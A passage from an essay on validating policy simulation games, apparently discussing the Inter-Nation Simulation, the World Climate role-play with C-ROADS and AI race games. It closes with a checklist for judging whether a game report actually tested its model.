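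Bremer also compared whole systems and found that the worlds produced by SIPER and by human players both looked most like the European states of the early nineteenth century. Among modern systems, they looked most like developing countries. When Bremer treated each turn as a year, the simulated worlds changed much faster than Western countries had in recent times and resembled countries preparing for war. The fit improved when each turn stood for a decade, and Bremer suggested that the model was better at long trends than at short-term changes.

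A model is harder to refute when its designer can freely choose how much time a turn represents. If compute in an AI race game grows by 58 per cent a turn, it grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year with half-year turns and about 1.6 with one-year turns. A designer who sets the turn length after looking at the data can match either rate. The designer should fix the length in the plan deposited before the first game.

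#### Matching results for the wrong reason

Nearly all the validation work tested whether similar inputs led to similar outputs in the simulation and in the world. Thorson's broader criticism was that anyone relying on a simulation for policy would probably also want its internal changes to correspond to those in the world, and the project had not established that they did.

A good fit to past data is weaker support for a model than it appears, because a ministry uses the model to ask what would happen if conditions changed. For example, recent growth in compute might be reproduced both by a model in which companies are limited by money and by one in which factories can't make chips any faster. Both fit the data as long as nothing changes. If a government then halved the companies' budgets, compute growth would drop sharply in the first model but might hardly change in the second.

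Thorson thought the simulation had still been moderately successful as a guide to research, and expected scholars in 2000 to acknowledge a great debt to it. Its failure was also informative, partly because its makers published the tests it failed.

### World Climate: teaching a model without testing it

World Climate, a role-playing game, uses its model very differently. Participants play delegates to United Nations climate talks, and each delegation pledges to limit its emissions. The facilitator enters the pledges in C-ROADS, a computer model of the climate, which calculates how much the world would warm by 2100. The first round of pledges usually falls short, and the delegates negotiate again.

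Nothing the delegates do can be evidence against C-ROADS. If the talks collapsed in every session, the model's relation between emissions and temperature would be as credible as before. Its developers check the model separately, by comparing its output with historical data and with the results of larger climate models.

The organisers can test the game's effect on the participants. Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, surveyed more than 2,000 people before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. Afterwards, the participants knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and more hope, and were more inclined to learn about the problem and act on it. People whose sense of urgency increased also tended to become more willing to act, but gains in knowledge were not associated with greater willingness.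 The gains were just as large among Americans who opposed government regulation of markets.

These results come from answers participants gave around the time of a session, and intentions to act often fade. A before-and-after comparison also can't show whether the role-play worked better than a good lecture would have. This matters because the few studies Thorson had seen did not find the Inter-Nation Simulation clearly better than case studies for teaching.

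A game can reasonably aim to teach its model rather than test it, as long as the organisers say which they intend. Brewer holds that a teaching game should be judged less harshly than a game meant to test a theory, and in a different way. Hermann, Phillips and Thorson say more generally that a theory is valid for a purpose to the extent that it achieves that purpose.

The results suggest that playing with a model changes what people believe and how strongly they feel about it, and there is no obvious reason why this should happen only when the model is sound. C-ROADS is based on decades of climate measurements. Players of an AI race game in the same format might leave with an equally strong sense of urgency, even though no evidence supports an accident coefficient of 4. The organisers could teach the parts with some evidence, such as the way compute accumulates, and use several accident formulas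 in the same session so that students see how much the ending depends on the choice of formula.

### A checklist for reading a game report

To judge whether a game tested its model, a reader can ask what result would have counted against the model, whether that result could have occurred in play, and whether the designers changed the model if it did.

A good answer to the first question is specific and was given before the games. Suppose a model predicts that the team in second place will cut its safety spending in 80 per cent of games. The designer plans 20 games and announces that cuts in 12 or fewer of them will count against the prediction. A result that low has about a 3 per cent chance if the model is right and about an 87 per cent chance if the true rate is 50 per cent. "The game explored the dynamics of competition" is not a good answer, because it is consistent with any result.

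Defenders of a model can also protect it from a failed prediction by making the prediction vaguer afterwards. Hermann, Phillips and Thorson contrast a theory in which certain conditions always lead to war with one in which they make war more likely. If the first theory fails, its defenders may restate it as the second. A reader can check whether "companies race" in the plan has become "companies tend to race" in the conclusions.

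The reader needs the rules, the role sheets and the override log to answer the second question. An instruction to finish first, or a spreadsheet that blocks cheating, can rule out a result in advance. The facilitator may also have removed an awkward result by hand. In every hybrid game, the answer is no for predictions about accident rates at a given level of spending, because the core model calculates those rates.

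The table applies the questions to work already described.

| Work | Result that would count against the model | Possible in play? | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nardin and Cutler | Patterns among nations that differ from real ones | Yes, and it occurred in 10 of 21 comparisons | Looked for the variables responsible |
| Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment | Similar behaviour at medium and high risk | Yes, and it occurred | Fitted a smaller model with a new strategy |
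| RAND's game on deterrence in space | Important actions missing from the model | Yes, and it occurred | Added signalling |
| Intelligence Rising | Governments keep pace with companies | Yes, but the designers had made it difficult | Later added a menu of policies |
| World Climate | None | No | Test the climate model separately |

A change to the model is a good sign, but the new model needs its own test. Researchers who add a strategy to fit their results will naturally find that the new model fits them. They need fresh games, with new players and a new prediction, to learn whether they have found something general. What changed also matters. If human teams refused to race and the designers raised the prize for winning until the teams raced, the designers protected their assumption about behaviour instead of revising it to reflect what the players did.

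Whether anyone can change the model may depend on who owns it. Bremer quotes the simulation specialist John Raser on TEMPER, a large Cold War computer model of international relations. Raser thought TEMPER's weaknesses were likely to be permanent because the people who controlled it had to justify it by using it for policy immediately. The Inter-Nation Simulation also had weaknesses, but it had stayed with its builders, who could treat them as starting points for improvement. A ministry that commissions an AI race game could pay for revisions and a second set of games in the original contract, before anyone knows whether the first set will support its policy.
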